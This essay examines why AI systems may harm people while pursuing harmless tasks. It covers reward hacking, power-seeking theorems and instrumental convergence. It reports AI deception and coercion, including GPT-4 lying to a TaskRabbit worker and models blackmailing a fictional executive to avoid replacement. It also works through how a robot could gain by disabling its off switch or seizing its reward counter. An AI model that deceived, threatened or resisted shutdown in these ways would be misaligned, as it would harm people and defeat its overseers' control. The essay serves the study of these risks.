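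Proxy B stops being safe once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen every day, while another rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. The first earns a true reward of 1 a day and nothing from proxy B. The second earns a daily average of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 in true reward and 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 from the proxy. Switching from the first robot's behavior to the second's therefore raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

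Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this is almost unavoidable. Across the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a proxy and the true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. A constant proxy is useless for training, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly omits nothing that affects the ranking. The result also holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random.

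The proof is short for a robot that can flip a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy must be best by both rewards, and some policy must be worst by both. Suppose the robot follows the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. So for any other policy, one value of p gives this mixture the same true reward as that policy, and one value gives it the same proxy reward. If these values were different, say 0.4 and 0.6, the mixture with p = 0.5 would have a higher true reward than the policy but a lower proxy reward, which would make the pair hackable. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The result also holds for policies that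 choose afresh in each situation, but the proof is more complicated.

Hacking is easier to rule out when the set of policies is finite, as is the set of policies that never act at random in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. For any true reward, some proxy can't be hacked even though it isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails when the policies differ in only one respect (formally, when their average counts of each action in each situation all lie on a single line). The result guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer can easily choose a different one, as Proxy A shows.

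The 2026 paper also extends the argument from rewards to environments. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, where it learned to move in ways that stopped monsters' fireballs from forming or made them disappear. Those movements wouldn't have worked in the real game. The paper proves that if a simulation has any error that affects the ranking of policies, a large enough set of policies will include some change that looks like an improvement in the simulation but makes things worse in reality. The possible damage grows with the length of the task. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and the simulation's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.001. The paper's rule of thumb then limits the disagreement between the simulation and reality over any two policies to about 0.1 points when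 planning extends roughly 10 steps ahead, and to about 10 points at roughly 100 steps.

### What the theorem does not show

A proxy is hackable if, somewhere among all possible policies, there is a switch from one to another that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and point out that their definition also counts absurd cases. For example, solving climate change would presumably have a high true reward but earn a dishwashing robot no points, so a switch from that policy to washing dishes makes the proxy hackable. Nobody expects the robot to find a solution to climate change while learning to wash dishes.

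The theorem also doesn't measure how much is lost. A proxy that slightly misjudges two policies counts as hackable, just like one that would lead to disaster. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive for a similar reason. It reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where the proxy was reasonable to begin with and the true reward ends up below a stated threshold. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and in 2022 they could still write that careful developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

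Experiments are a better guide to what training finds. Skalse and colleagues cite one by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for the true reward in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapses as the proxy keeps rising. A designer who checks only the early results may trust a proxy that is about to fail.

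The theorem rules out "the score leaves out only details" as a general defence. Some details can be left out safely, but a designer has to know which policies the system can reach to identify those details.

### Assignments in words

A person who asks an assistant to "find a cheaper supplier" doesn't add that lying, threats, burglary and child labour are forbidden. Such a list would be endless, and most employees would be insulted to receive one. The request can be this short only because the two people share norms, so the speaker can rely on the assistant to know what people normally accept, to notice when something unusual calls for a question, and to care about the answer.

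Dharna and colleagues observe that designers leave limits unstated because they expect a system to approach a task roughly as a person would. These limits matter more for an agent with an email account than for a checkers program, because the agent's tools enforce very few of the limits its employer takes for granted.

Skalse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about rewards for narrow tasks. If the true reward includes everything people care about, then rewarding a robot only for washing dishes uses a proxy for it. Their theorem then applies, and so does the second premise, even though the task is small and harmless.

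A modern language model has an advantage over the boat, which had no information about racing beyond the points. The model's training text covers the norms that an instruction takes for granted, so words can convey much more of the intent to it than a score could. Leaving those norms unstated is therefore less serious, provided the model applies what it has learned. People share these norms and still sometimes do only what the words require. Rudner and Toner describe companies that want their staff to understand a subject and require everyone to attend a yearly training session, which the staff attend but mostly ignore.

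Developers can also ask people to judge the results instead of describing the task in advance, since a good outcome is often easier to recognise than to define. The judges' impressions then become the proxy, and they can also be wrong. For example, one simulated robot learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

### From gaming to harm

Strong evidence supports the second premise, that assignments omit part of the intent. This happens in games with only a few rules as well as in instructions to an assistant. But the boat, the brick and the StarCraft agents hurt nobody. In 2021, Rudner and Toner thought that the simplest flaws usually become obvious before anyone puts a system to use, and that flaws in simple, narrowly defined applications were unlikely to do much damage.

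They worried more about flaws that take a long time to show or appear only at large scale. Their main example is social media, where companies train systems to recommend whatever keeps people on the site. For some users, that appears to include disinformation and extremist material. Keeping people interested is a harmless assignment on its face, but it left out an important condition, that the system shouldn't radicalise anyone. The evidence that recommendations radicalise people is less direct than a video of a boat going in circles, because people also choose what to watch.

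The boat repeatedly crashed into other boats, and the crashes did not affect its score. They were harmless because the boats were simulated, but the same policy would have earned the same score with people aboard. The crashes were also incidental, since the boat could have scored just as many points with no other boats in the lagoon. For the argument to extend to serious harm, there must be tasks in which hurting someone helps the AI succeed.

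## Why a harmless task can favour harmful means

A system with a harmless task can gain from causing harm in two ways. It may use up something people need, if their loss doesn't lower its score. It may also act against people directly, because they could interrupt it or have something it can use.

### Using up what the score leaves out

Imagine a program that controls a dam and can release nine units of water a day to a farm and a village. Let x be the farm's share and y the village's. The dam's owner cares about both, and each extra unit does less good than the one before, so the true value of a day's water is √x + √y. The owner tells the program to make the harvest as large as possible, which means maximising √x. She doesn't mention the village because it has always had water. At first the farm and the village get four units each, and the ninth unit runs into the sea.

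| Farm (x) | Village (y) | Proxy (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.24 | 4.24 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.65 | 4.06 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The program first sends the spare unit to the farm, which raises the true value from 4.00 to 4.24 and takes water from no one. Any more water for the farm has to come from the village. Each extra unit still increases the harvest, so the program keeps taking water until the village has none and the true value has fallen to 3.00. If the owner checks the true value when the farm is getting 7 units, she will find it higher than at the start. Two-thirds of the fall from the peak happens when the program takes the village's last unit.

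In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, each has a minimum, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a score that counts only some of the attributes and rises with each one it counts. The robot then changes the world in small steps until the score is as high as possible. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm the robot uses.

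If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its minimum. This is because, if the village still had some water, the robot could raise the score by moving a little of it to the farm, so it would not have finished. The owner may care about the village, but that makes no difference because the score doesn't include her feelings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state is not necessarily bad, since the counted attributes may have gained more than the others lost.

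They also applied the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and these compete for users' limited attention. The system's score counts only the first two. In the calculation, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly to below its starting point. It ends below that point whichever two attributes the designers choose to count. These results come from a formula rather than a real website, but they are consistent with the previous section's concern about flaws that take time to show.

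### When the loss has no floor

With the dam alone, the true value can't fall below 3.00, because the village can't receive less than no water. If the program can also pump out the village's wells and send that water to the farm, the village's share can go below zero, and each unit below zero takes 1 off the true value. With 16 units for the farm and −7 for the village, the true value is 4 − 7 = −3. With 100 and −91, it is 10 − 91 = −81. The harvest is still growing, so the program has no reason to stop pumping.

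Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for losses like this. For any level of true value, however low, the robot will eventually push the world to that level or below, whichever attributes the score counts, if some uncounted attribute can fall low enough. This happens exactly when, for every level of true value, the attainable states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad. A typical case is when every attribute has diminishing returns, so that a further unit eventually adds almost nothing for the resources it takes.

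The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot can push at least one incomplete score towards its maximum while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Most things people care about can only fall to some minimum, as when a well runs dry. This limits the loss, but a village may still end up with no water.

### What can be traded away

In the model, everything competes for the same resources and the robot can move them freely. This is often false in practice. A robot that washes mugs cannot turn its owner's health into clean mugs, so this mechanism doesn't threaten her health, even though the score omits it. The risk depends on which omitted things the system can reach and exchange for a better score.

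An agent might be asked to find a cheaper supplier. A supplier can lower its price by running its factory more efficiently, but also by underpaying its workers or skipping a safety inspection. An agent that compares only prices will favour the cheapest supplier even if its price is low because it mistreats its workers or neglects safety. The agent can do this without lying or breaking into anything.

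In the model, the robot also keeps going until the score can rise no further, and nobody changes the score in the meantime. If the robot had stopped after using the ninth unit of water, it would have done only good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot improves the true value if it has to leave the uncounted attributes unchanged and the score values the others correctly. It can also do so if a person keeps revising the score, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

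An AI whose score gives some weight to people can still harm them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent can spoil a unit of order in one region of a simple universe and use the energy to restore a unit in another. Suppose the agent values a unit at 2 in region A and at 1 in region B, where people live. Each transfer from B to A lowers its score by 1 and raises it by 2, so it keeps stripping B as long as there is something to restore in A.

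Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that everybody already knew that agents treat badly whatever they don't care about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. He also argues that designers set the weights and could give the human region a large one, so that the transfers would run towards people. That would work in the model, where people's interests are represented by a single region with a single weight. An assignment such as "find a cheaper supplier" has no such weight to adjust, and the people who could be harmed may not have occurred to anyone.

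### Goals that help with other goals

Revising a score protects people only if the system does not prevent them from changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention this condition, and the more alarming half of the case for the third premise starts from it.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless specifically counteracted, rather than a human-like urge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

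Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine would have reason to harm people without hating them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to show that the danger need not come from a wicked one, and he did not predict that this would happen. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had imagined a similar case, in which a system with the task of proving a famous mathematical conjecture turns the planet and everyone on it into computers.

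Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a simpler example. A robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it any interest in its own survival. The robot only has to understand what a switch does, without the vast abilities and unlimited goal that the paperclip machine needs.

But a system can have a reason to do something and still not do it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between something being useful to have and being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. People writing about AI often show that money or power would be useful to a system and then assume that the system will pursue them.

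### Three doors behind one button

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether the tendency is real or comes from imagining machines as people. In a small example that illustrates the main idea, a robot can press "off" or "on". Pressing "off" leads to one permanent outcome, while pressing "on" leads to a room with three doors, each with a different permanent outcome behind it. Once the robot reaches an outcome, it receives that outcome's reward at every step.

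Suppose we know nothing about the rewards, so we draw one at random for each outcome, independently and from the same range of numbers. Each of the four outcomes then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. Pressing "on" leads to three of them, so it has a three in four chance of being the best choice.

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 is behind "off" in 6 of these and behind "on" in the other 18. In the theorem, "most" reward functions favour one choice if at least as many rearrangements like these favour it as favour the other.

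The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a situation s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the greatest total reward that the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward it gets merely for being there already. The average covers many possible reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the agent values later rewards. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome behind "off" has a power of 0.5, because the agent has to take whatever it gets. The room with three doors has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the highest of three random draws.

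Shutdown is a permanent state. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward over unlimited time will prefer to end up somewhere other than any one such state, as long as it has alternatives. They use the video game *Pac-Man* as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game is over and only one state remains, but a player who stays alive has thousands of permanent possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's normal points.

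This result concerns agents that look far ahead. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so the three doors come too late to matter and "on" is no more likely than "off" to be best.

The advantage of "on" also depends on the robot being able to choose the best of the three doors. If it ended up behind one at random, it would be comparing the reward for "off" with the average reward behind the three doors, and for evenly spread rewards each would be equally likely to be higher.

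None of this refers to hurting people, and keeping options open can even protect things. Turner and colleagues suggest that most rewards would lead a robot to avoid immediately breaking a vase in its path, because it can't undo the breakage. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from anyone else. The theorem covers optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Real systems are not optimal and rarely observe everything, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over.

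### Designers do not draw rewards at random

The obvious objection is that designers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad calls this weakness "designer neutrality". A theorem that assumes almost nothing about the people who build a system can show, at most, that they should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues largely accept this. They note that designers try to choose good rewards, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

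In the example with the four outcomes, a designer could give the highest reward to "off", but the robot would then switch itself off and never fetch any coffee. Useful tasks nearly always require a system to be running, so even a designer who chooses rewards carefully will tend to give high ones to outcomes that require staying on. The coffee argument therefore doesn't depend on the rewards being random. Designers can do better by also rewarding the robot for stopping when someone tells it to, but they have to balance the two rewards. If the reward for stopping is too small, the robot may resist being stopped, and if it is too large, the robot may provoke people into stopping it.

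There is also a gap between the reward and the system that training produces. In an online exchange involving Elstner, one participant argued that the theorems are about choosing from a collection of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent will probably seek power. The other agreed about Turner's own work, but said that later work by Victoria Krakovna pointed more directly towards individual trained agents. Thorstad groups that work with results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown rather than achieving power.

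### Random desires and weak biases

Unlike most critics, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who could want anything, and assigns each way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her desires. Before learning anything about her, we expect the same number for every world, consider values above and below it equally likely, and treat the numbers as independent. Gallow then asks which choices Sia's rationality alone makes more likely.

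In a single choice between two acts, an AI with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either one. For every set of desires that makes stealing a computer better than leaving it alone, an equally probable opposite set makes it worse. With three or more options, the probabilities can differ slightly. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia, a hypothetical AI, has a 38% chance of picking one act, 33% for another and 29% for the last.

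Gallow finds that rationality favours acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. The last bias confirms the reasoning about the three doors. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for many days, and taking one ends the game. She will probably turn down the first prize, because she would take it only if she preferred it to every later one.

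A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to gamble with its own existence. Gallow imagines that an agent, Sia, can either choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. An agent that forms a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play, because many plans begin with playing and only one begins with the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

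Goal preservation looks like the most solid item on Bostrom's list, and Gallow agrees that it is often rational. If Sia changes her desires, her future self will act on the new ones, which is rarely the best way to satisfy the old ones. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its current goals, so an agent doesn't violate this requirement by dropping a goal.

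A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper replied that developers will plausibly build systems that judge the future by their present values, whether or not rationality demands it. People roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. What developers are likely to build seems more important for predicting behaviour than what rationality demands. A system trained to finish long projects has to keep its aim, and doing so out of habit would have the same effect as doing so because reason required it.

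The argument assumes that money or survival "promotes" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers two accounts of what that could mean. On one, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable. On the other, promotion depends on how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

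These criticisms weaken the claim that nearly any intelligent system would be dangerous by default. They weaken the coffee case less, because there we know the robot's goal and know that it needs to stay on to achieve it. Gallow recommends studying the desires that AI systems are likely to have, rather than reasoning in the abstract about all possible desires.

### Small tasks and the price of harm

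The goal makes a large difference. Making as many paperclips as possible is a task without end, so more resources always help. Gallow's counterexample is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or invent new technology, because either would delay the milk. Most tasks people give assistants are more like delivering the milk than making the paperclips.

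A small task reduces the incentive to use harmful means, but may not remove it. Suppose the coffee robot is designed only to maximise the probability that the coffee arrives, and its owner switches it off on one trip in a hundred. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 99% of the time. Suppose it can also disable the switch without losing time, but the owner might notice and unplug it. If that risk is 2%, tampering lowers its chance of success to 98%, so it should leave the switch alone. If the risk is 0.1%, tampering raises the chance to 99.9%.

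An agent has reason to choose a harmful method only if it still looks better than the ordinary one after accounting for possible failure, punishment and lost time. These drawbacks often favour good behaviour. For example, lying to a supplier may win one discount but ruin the next negotiation. If the agent's employer checks its work, the lie might also end the assignment.

Some people argue that superintelligent systems will find such costs low. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. That is true of distaste or guilt, but whether the owner notices the broken switch depends on the owner and the robot's skill, and more skill could lower the risk. However, a more capable robot would also have more ways to get the coffee without causing harm, such as going when nobody is likely to switch it off.

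Once the owner is walking over to turn the robot off, it has no chance of completing its task if it leaves the switch alone. A risky attempt to resist improves its odds, even if the attempt will probably fail. A system that pursues only its task is therefore most likely to act against people when it expects them to stop it.

### Taking control of the reward

A small task also gives little protection if the system's real aim is the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so it can interfere with how it receives its reward. They review arguments that very general learners of this type would seek power without limit, including over people. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised learner that Hutter defined mathematically and no computer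 could fully run.

Suppose a computer counts the points that the robot earns for putting mugs in the sink. If the robot plans its actions to get as many points as possible, it could move mugs, but it would do better to take over the computer and set the count to its maximum. People might change the computer back, so the robot would then have a reason to keep them away from it. Another lock or guard could always make the robot's control a little more secure, so this effort would have no natural end, even though the owner assigned only a small task.

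Several conditions have to hold before a learner would do this:

- It aims at the reward signal itself, rather than at the tidy kitchen that the signal was supposed to measure.
- It understands, or can find out by experiment, that the signal and the kitchen can come apart.
- It plans far enough ahead for later rewards to repay the effort of taking control.
- It has some way of reaching whatever produces the reward.
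- It expects to keep control despite people's attempts to stop it, or at least to gain more by trying than by continuing to work.

People disagree most about what the system will aim for. As with the robot that headed for the window, a system can learn different goals from the same reward. Here it could learn to collect points or to put mugs in the sink. Thorstad warns against confusing what a training procedure optimises with what the resulting system pursues, and notes that some researchers doubt that trained systems will internally maximise anything. A language-model agent usually gets no reward while it works. It might still pursue a score that it expects or imagines, but that claim needs separate evidence.

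Whether the conditions about reach and resistance hold depends on the agent's abilities and surroundings. An agent with a command line, for example, may be able to reach the machine that scores it. A human overseer who approves or rejects the work also helps determine the reward, and an agent can influence a person with words.

Cohen and colleagues also described a learner without this incentive. Under a formal assumption, which they examined empirically, it eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward, so it has no reason to change that world. They proved that it comes to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor. The incentive therefore depends on how designers set up the learning, though a proof about an idealised agent doesn't show that anyone can build a practical one.

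### How much the premise has to prove

Thorstad's main objection is that arguments of this kind move from a modest claim to a much stronger one. Money and power would plausibly help with many goals, but it is less certain that a wide range of agents will pursue them. A global catastrophe would require agents to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no theorem showing that agents would do so. He writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

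He also objects that the models' agents are clever enough to defeat humanity but don't grasp the reasons against it, although existing language models can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Some of the threats might also have easy technical remedies. Two years later, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, looked at the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concluded that none shows it to be strong enough to support the argument for an existential threat.

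The theorems suggest that Thorstad is right about catastrophe, but the third premise requires much less. It requires only that some high-scoring strategies sacrifice or attack things the assignment omits. The dam example shows how a sacrifice can raise the score, even if the program doesn't seek power and isn't unusually clever. The coffee robot example shows how acting against a person can help complete the task, but only if the robot cares about little besides the task and either expects to get away with it or has nothing to lose. Thorstad's point about the bank therefore raises the question of whether training gives actual systems other concerns strong enough to outweigh the task.

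The robot also had only a switch to tamper with. An agent with an email account is more likely to face a person who has decided to shut it down, and the easiest way to stop that person may be to lie to them or threaten them, as researchers have since found in staged blackmail experiments.

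## Deceiving and threatening people to finish a task

When a person's decision blocks a task, an agent may be able to finish the task by changing that decision. The fourth premise is that some effective strategies do this through deception or coercion. Programs have done both in experiments, including a well-known one in which language models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. Researchers arranged much more of the result in some experiments than in others.

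### Lies, threats, pressure and force

Suppose an agent looking for a cheaper supplier has found a factory whose owner won't sell below $10 a unit. The agent could deceive her by saying that a rival has offered $8 when no rival has. It could coerce her without lying, by threatening to report her unpaid taxes unless she charges $8. It could also break into her ordering system and change the price, which is closer to force because her decision no longer matters.

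Manipulation is harder to define than lying or threatening, because there is no sharp line between it and ordinary persuasion. Suppose the agent learns that the owner's mother is dying, and sends the owner friendly messages late every night until she is too tired to argue. It gets the lower price without lying or threatening, but it does so by wearing down her judgement rather than by giving her a reason to agree.

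Most recent philosophical work on coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, describes the tradition that followed as treating coercion, roughly, as a way of putting pressure on another person's will by means of threats. In simplified form, Nozick's account says that a blackmailer coerces the factory owner out of charging $10 if:

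- the blackmailer aims to stop her charging $10;
- the blackmailer tells her that charging it will have a bad consequence, which the blackmailer will bring about;
- she believes this;
- she lowers the price, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* points out that coercion on this account occurs only if the victim gives in, so a blackmail letter that she throws away is only an attempt. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, notes that a successful bluff still coerces. An agent that gets its way by threatening to publish photographs it doesn't have has therefore both deceived and coerced its victim.

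A threat proposes to make someone worse off than a baseline, which could be what they expect to happen or how they ought to be treated. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. A new customer who tells a factory owner "lower your price or we will buy elsewhere" is only bargaining, because the owner neither expected the sale nor was owed it.

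### Can a program coerce anyone?

Nozick's conditions for coercion include an aim, and people disagree about whether programs have aims. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* separates accounts that focus on the coercer from accounts that explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes, and places most work since Nozick in the second group. On those accounts, the sender's inner life matters much less, because the factory owner has the same two options whether a person or a program wrote the threat.

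A useful test of whether a system is threatening someone or only repeating words is whether it makes threats when they would help it and refrains when they wouldn't. If it does, we can predict what it will do by treating its threats as a means to an end. A parrot that has learned to say "your money or your life" fails this test, because it says the same thing to an empty room.

The law professor Peter Salib takes a similar approach to the blackmail experiments. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), he argues that the incentives AI systems face are the best guide to their behaviour, which is therefore purposeful in a behaviourist sense. He does not claim that they have true intentions or experiences. Purpose in the behaviourist sense is enough for the fourth premise, which concerns how strategies affect people rather than whether the system is guilty of anything.

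### The hand in front of the camera

The simplest case of deception involves no language. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human judgements instead of a hand-coded score. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that was closer to the desired behaviour. A second program learned to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the robot.

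One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI said it addressed this by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The robot could learn to fool viewers without planning to or knowing what a viewer was. If the hand visibly misses the object in one clip and happens to stop in front of it in another, a person who can't judge the depth will prefer the second clip, and training will make that movement more likely. The same process taught another robot arm to exploit a flaw in a formula by flipping a Lego brick instead of lifting it. That movement was useless, but exploiting a flaw in a person's eyesight produces a false belief.

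The risk is greater where faking success is easier than achieving it. Nobody was harmed in this case, and the researchers fixed the problem with a few lines on the screen, partly because they could find out what the hand was really doing. A manager who approves an agent's summary of 400 supplier contracts may not have time to check what the agent really did.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, told a more famous lie when outside testers examined it before its release in March 2023. The task was to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed that a vision impairment made it hard to see the images. The worker then solved the puzzle. When the testers had the model reason aloud,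 it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse.

Retellings of this story often leave out important context. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, point out that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit. The researcher also browsed the web for GPT-4, which couldn't do so itself. Since the prompts and transcript aren't public, outsiders can't tell whether the researcher gave hints that encouraged the lie.

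So the case is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring somebody, and no evidence of how often it would lie. It is better evidence that the model was able to deceive, because it answered the worker's question on the spot with a plausible excuse that fit its request. The harm was slight, but a person outside the laboratory made a decision based on a program's false statement.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

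Coercion can also arise without language, as a pattern of punishment and reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, a player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

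In 2012, the scientists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can use such responses to fix how the two players share their gains. Count each player's gain as the points above the 1 that both would get by defecting. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's average gain is three times the victim's. The extortioner only has to remember the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in cooperation | Extortioner's gain − 3 × victim's gain |
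|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column shows the change from what the extortioner has just done to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After both cooperate, for example, it falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. Over a long game, these changes must average out to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The numbers in the last column are 26 times these changes, so they average out to zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the victim's, whatever the victim does.

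If the victim always defects, both players end up with 1 point a round. If the victim cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner averages about 2.56 and the victim 1.52. If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The extortioner scores (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) ÷ 11, or about 3.73, while the victim scores (7 × 3) ÷ 11, or about 1.91. A victim that only wants more points does best by always cooperating, although the extortioner gains three points for each point the victim gains.

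Chris Lu and colleagues found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) that a learning program can discover extortion without being programmed to use it or shown examples. They rewarded the program for the points it scored over a series of games, during which its opponent was also learning. The program learned to play so that its opponent, in trying to score points, gave in.

Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline. By giving in, the victim earns 1.91 points, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection but less than the 3 it could have earned with a fair partner. The extortioner also made no spoken demand. Still, the experiment shows that a reward for points can be enough to produce conditional pressure if the other player responds to incentives. The opponent was an easy target because it was a program that adjusted to its own score. A person who noticed the pattern might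 refuse to give in out of anger, leaving both players with 1 point.

### The blackmail experiments

Language models can write threats. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested 16 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies.

In the best-known scenario, the model works as an email agent for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions give it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The company emails it reads show that an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with a model that has different goals. In some versions, colleagues have already tried and failed to talk him out of it. Other emails show that Kyle is having an affair. The model can send email, and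 nobody tells it to threaten anyone.

Salib quotes part of a message in which a Claude model told Kyle that "all relevant parties" would receive detailed documentation of his affair if he went ahead with the wipe, but that the information would stay confidential if he cancelled it. The message contains a demand backed by a threat, but Kyle was fictional and did not have to give in, so in Nozick's terms this was attempted coercion.

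Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). Willison's blog post, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces the study's main chart, which is based on 100 runs per model and shows a rate of 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chart covers only five of the 16 models, so its lowest figure may not be the lowest in the study. Nearly all of the 16 showed some willingness to blackmail, according to CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*.

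### The assigned goal and the threat of replacement

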